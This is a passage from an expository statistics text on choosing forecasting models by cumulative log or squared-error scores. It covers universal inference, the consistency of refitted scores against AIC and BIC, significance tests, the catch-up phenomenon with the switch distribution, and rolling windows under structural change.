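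When both models have unknown parameters, refitting the favoured model before each forecast and maximizing the rival's likelihood restores the guarantee:

$$R_n=\frac{\prod_{t=1}^{n}q_{\hat\theta_{1:t-1}}(y_t)}{\max_\eta\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\eta(y_t)} .$$

The first forecast needs a starting value of $\theta$ that does not depend on the data. If the rival family is true with parameter $\eta_0$, the denominator is at least as large as the likelihood of $\eta_0$. $R_n$ is therefore no larger than the ratio with that likelihood in the denominator, which is an e-value because the numerator is a product of forecasts made before their outcomes were observed. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes $R_n$ as an out-of-sample likelihood for the alternative divided by an in-sample likelihood for the null, so overfitting raises only the null's likelihood. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity*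 (2023) uses this ratio to test whether a density belongs to the very large class of log-concave densities.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) introduced a version that fits the favoured model once, on one half of the data. It then compares the two models on the other half, using the parameters that maximize the rival's likelihood there. This version needs almost no assumptions about the models beyond independent observations. It can therefore test how many normal components a mixture has, where the usual likelihood-ratio statistic has an intractable distribution.

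The guarantee makes the test conservative. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the 95% confidence interval based on the test is about twice as wide as the standard interval, with an average squared half-width of about $16/n$ compared with $3.84/n$. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) cites simulations in which the split test was highly conservative, and a study that found its power reasonable in regular models.

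The refitted version is also hard to satisfy. Suppose the favoured model has two parameters, the rival has one, and scoring covers outcomes 11 to 100. In the large-sample approximation, refitting lowers the favoured model's score by 2.3 nats on average, and maximizing over the same 90 outcomes raises the rival's by 0.5. To lead by 3.0 nats despite this disadvantage of 2.8, the favoured model needs an advantage of about 5.8 nats at the best parameter values. A lead of less than 3.0 nats is not evidence for the rival, since it may only reflect the disadvantage.

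### How often the total picks too large a model

A selection method is consistent if, when one of the candidate models is true, the chance of choosing the simplest true one approaches 1 as the record grows. Whether selection by a refitted score is consistent depends on when scoring begins.

In the normal example, let the true mean be 0. Model A correctly fixes it at 0, and Model B has an unnecessary parameter because it estimates the mean. B's refitted lead over outcomes $n_0+1$ to $N$ is approximately

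$$\tfrac12\big(Z_N^2-Z_{n_0}^2\big)-\tfrac12\ln\frac N{n_0},\qquad Z_n=\sqrt n\,\bar y_n .$$

Each $Z_n$ has a standard normal distribution, so the first part stays about the same size however long the record is. If scoring always starts after ten outcomes, the penalty grows without limit as the record lengthens, and B's chance of winning falls toward zero. Starting halfway through the record instead keeps the penalty at ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, and B's chance of winning hardly changes.

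| Record length | Refitted score from outcome 11 | Refitted score on the second half | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 21% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 21% | 16% | 0.2% |

The table shows how often each method chooses B. AIC and the second-half score never become reliable at rejecting the extra parameter. The second-half score has about the same average penalty for estimation as AIC, but it does slightly worse because it is computed from only half of the data.

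Several results for squared error follow the same pattern. *On the selection of forecasting models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2003; journal version 2006) shows that ranking models by squared error in simulated out-of-sample forecasts selects overparameterized models with positive probability under standard assumptions, which increases forecast errors in finite samples. Suitable information criteria, by contrast, are consistent for the best approximating model among the candidates.

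Rissanen's predictive least squares, proposed in 1986, adds up squared one-step errors from the earliest possible forecast onwards. In time-series models that forecast each value from the previous $k$ values, known as autoregressions, Wei showed in 1992 that

$$\ln\frac{\text{total squared error}}{n}=\text{BIC}(k)+\text{a remainder smaller than }\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

BIC here is the logarithm of the fitted error variance plus $k\ln n/n$. Predictive least squares therefore has the same leading penalty as BIC, and Wei proved that predictive least squares is consistent. According to Costantini and Kunst's summary, consistency requires the share of the record that is scored to approach 100%.

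Ing, in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, studied what happens when scoring starts after a share $\delta$ of the record. If the true autoregression has infinitely many terms, the models selected this way forecast, in the long run, as well as those selected by a criterion with penalty $Pk/n$, where

$$P=1+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{1-\delta}.$$

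AIC has $P=2$. For prequential scoring, $P$ is 3.6 when scoring starts after one tenth of the record, 2.4 when it starts halfway, and close to 2 when it starts near the end.

Ing's results imply that the choice of $\delta$ should depend on the true autoregression. If it has finitely many terms, $\delta$ should shrink towards zero so that the method is consistent. If it has infinitely many terms whose coefficients decay slowly, $\delta$ should approach 1, because a smaller $\delta$ imposes a heavier penalty and so excludes terms that would improve the forecasts. If the coefficients decay exponentially, a wide range of values of $\delta$ works.

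Ing proposes a method for all three cases, which applies a BIC-like criterion to an early part of the record and then to the whole. If both give the same number of terms, the true number is probably finite and the forecaster keeps that choice. Otherwise she uses AIC. The proof covers very long records, and Ing does not settle how long the early part should be in practice.

Choosing a slightly overlarge model may do little harm to forecasts. One unnecessary parameter estimated from 1,000 outcomes reduces the log-likelihood by only 0.0005 nats per forecast. Consistency matters more to a scientist who wants to know whether a variable has any effect.

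### Adding a significance test to the choice

Some forecasters keep the simpler model unless the larger one is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst tested this practice on simulated records of 50 to 200 values. They chose a model by comparing squared errors over the second half of each record, with and without a significance test at the 5% level, and used it to forecast one further value.

In the main experiment, the simpler model forecast each value from the previous one, and the larger model also used the previous random shock. Comparing the scores without a test was like using a test with a significance level of around 20%, close to the 21% in the table. With 50 observations, adding a bootstrapped Diebold-Mariano test improved forecasts when the simpler model was true or nearly true. With 100 observations, the comparison without a test gave better forecasts for most parameter values.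 The uncorrected Diebold-Mariano test and the Giacomini-White test favoured the simpler model too strongly.

The other experiments had more mixed results. In one, the researchers simulated inflation from a model fitted to British data. With 200 observations, the mean squared error was 0.183 for the simpler model and 0.206 for the larger one. Choosing by past errors gave 0.191, and adding the uncorrected Diebold-Mariano test lowered this to 0.183 because the test nearly always chose the simpler model. The paper concludes that the test made forecasts worse in this experiment, which contradicts the reported errors.

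Costantini and Kunst conclude overall that a test does not systematically improve forecasts, which fits the evidence. Requiring a significant difference adds a further penalty on the larger model, whether or not one is warranted. This requirement makes more sense when replacing a model is expensive. A utility that would have to retrain its staff could reasonably demand a clear lead, but one that can change models freely should usually use the model it expects to forecast best.

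### The best total and the best next forecast

The model with the highest total may not be the one to use tomorrow. Suppose a richer model has ten more parameters than a simpler one and an advantage of 0.05 nats per outcome at the best parameter values. After $i$ outcomes, estimating the extra parameters costs $10/(2i)$ nats per forecast. Its expected gain on the next forecast is therefore

$$0.05-\frac5i,$$

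which becomes positive after 100 outcomes. If scoring starts after outcome 20, the expected total lead after $n$ outcomes is approximately

$$0.05\,(n-20)-5\ln\frac n{20}.$$

| Outcomes so far | Richer model's expected gain on the next forecast (nats) | Its expected total lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.050 | −3.1 |
| 100 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 200 | +0.025 | −2.5 |
| 286 | +0.033 | 0 |
| 400 | +0.038 | +4.0 |

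Between outcomes 100 and 286, the richer model forecasts better but has the lower total, because the total still includes its early losses. An analyst who chooses the model with the higher total switches 186 outcomes too late and loses about 4 nats on average.

AIC estimates how well the fitted models would forecast now, so it leaves out those early losses. In this example, AIC favours the richer model in expectation from outcome 100, whereas BIC does so only from about outcome 527. The drawback of AIC's quicker response is that, when the extra parameter is unnecessary, AIC still includes it 16% of the time.

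van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. They illustrate it with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, comparing a model that forecasts each character from the one before with a model that uses the previous two. The first model was better for about 100,000 characters and built a lead of 40,000 bits, or 27,700 nats. The second then forecast better, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. A Bayesian average of the models, which weights them by their past probabilities, kept forecasting like the first model for those 210,000 characters.

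### Switching between models

The proposed remedy, the switch distribution, is a Bayesian average over sequences of models instead of single models. One sequence might use the simpler model until outcome 100 and the richer one afterwards. Each sequence has a prior probability, and the data raise or lower its weight according to its log score.

In one version of their algorithm, each model has two weights, one for sequences that may switch again and one for sequences that will not. After each outcome, the algorithm multiplies both weights by the probability that the model gave to the outcome. It then takes a small share of the weights for sequences that may switch again, roughly $1/n$ after $n$ outcomes, and redistributes it among all the models. A model that has fallen far behind can therefore recover quickly once it starts to forecast better. The running time is proportional to the number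 of outcomes times the number of models.

The prior probability of a switch limits what the method can gain. With a prior of $1/(t(t+1))$ for a switch at outcome $t$, the penalty for switching at character 100,000 is about 33 bits, which is negligible compared with the gain of 40,000 bits. In the ten-parameter example, the penalty for switching at exactly outcome 100 is 9.2 nats, but the gain is only 4.0. Averaging over neighbouring switch times reduces the penalty, but switching may still not improve the score in so short a record.

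van Erven and colleagues prove that the method is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. They also prove that it attains the best possible worst-case rate of cumulative loss in some problems where the true distribution lies outside every model. For histograms of a smooth density, this loss grows like $n^{1/3}$, while earlier results suggest that ordinary Bayesian averaging has an extra factor of $(\ln n)^{2/3}$.

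Van Erven and colleagues claim to resolve the conflict between AIC and BIC, but Yang had shown that, in some regression problems, no method can be both consistent and optimal in the worst case at every sample size. They suspect that their results avoid this limit because they measure cumulative loss, but they have no proof. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* says, more cautiously, that the switch distribution combines "almost the best of AIC and BIC".

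Some Bayesians objected that a large catch-up effect shows that the models or priors are poor and should be improved. The ordinary Bayesian average does imply that the effect in *Dorian Gray* was practically impossible. If a distribution is true, the chance that another beats it by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$, which is $2^{-40{,}000}$ here. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but reply that people often have to forecast with imperfect ones. That is a good defence of switching for forecasting, but not for interpreting the chosen model as a description of how the data arose.

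### When the process itself changes

The catch-up phenomenon can occur even when the process that generates the data stays the same. If the process changes, old data can also distort the parameter estimates, and a rolling window limits this distortion.

Suppose the town's daily demand has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean rises permanently by 10 after day 300. Thirty days later, an average of all the data is still 9.1 too low, and its expected loss is 0.41 nats per forecast. An average of the last 30 days uses only data from after the rise, and its expected loss is 0.017 nats per forecast. The table compares the two methods' expected losses from not knowing the mean.

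| Period | All past data (nats) | 30-day window (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 31–300, before the change | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Days 301–400, after the change | 37.8 | 6.9 |
| Days 301–400, if the mean had not changed | 0.1 | 1.7 |

With the window, the model loses an extra 3.3 nats before the change but saves 31 nats in the 100 days after it. A model with more parameters loses more before the change, because estimating them lowers its score more. If the change is smaller or comes later, the window can lose more than it saves.

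An extreme way to adapt is to forecast that the next value will equal the last one. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports simulations of such forecasts for the explanatory variables in a regression. Forecasting them this way improved accuracy when a break had just occurred and was therefore predictable, but reduced it when there was no break or when the break came without warning. If a break occurred after the data ended and the explanatory variables also needed forecasting, the break caused most of the error, and the choice of model made almost no difference.

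Structural change also weakens the link between past scores and the best future model. Inoue and Kilian show that, if the models do not account for the change, both information criteria and out-of-sample comparisons may select a model with a higher expected squared error than the best available one. Scoring only recent outcomes makes the comparison more relevant but noisier. If the individual score differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, their mean over the last 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.03. Recent scores can therefore reveal a large change in the models' relative performance, but a lead of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

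A graph of the cumulative lead shows when one model began to gain on the other, but not why. The richer model may have learned its parameters, or the process may have changed. Fixed-fit scores can help separate these explanations because they use the same parameters throughout the test period. If the fixed-fit lead also changes direction by more than its standard error would explain, parameter learning cannot be the reason.
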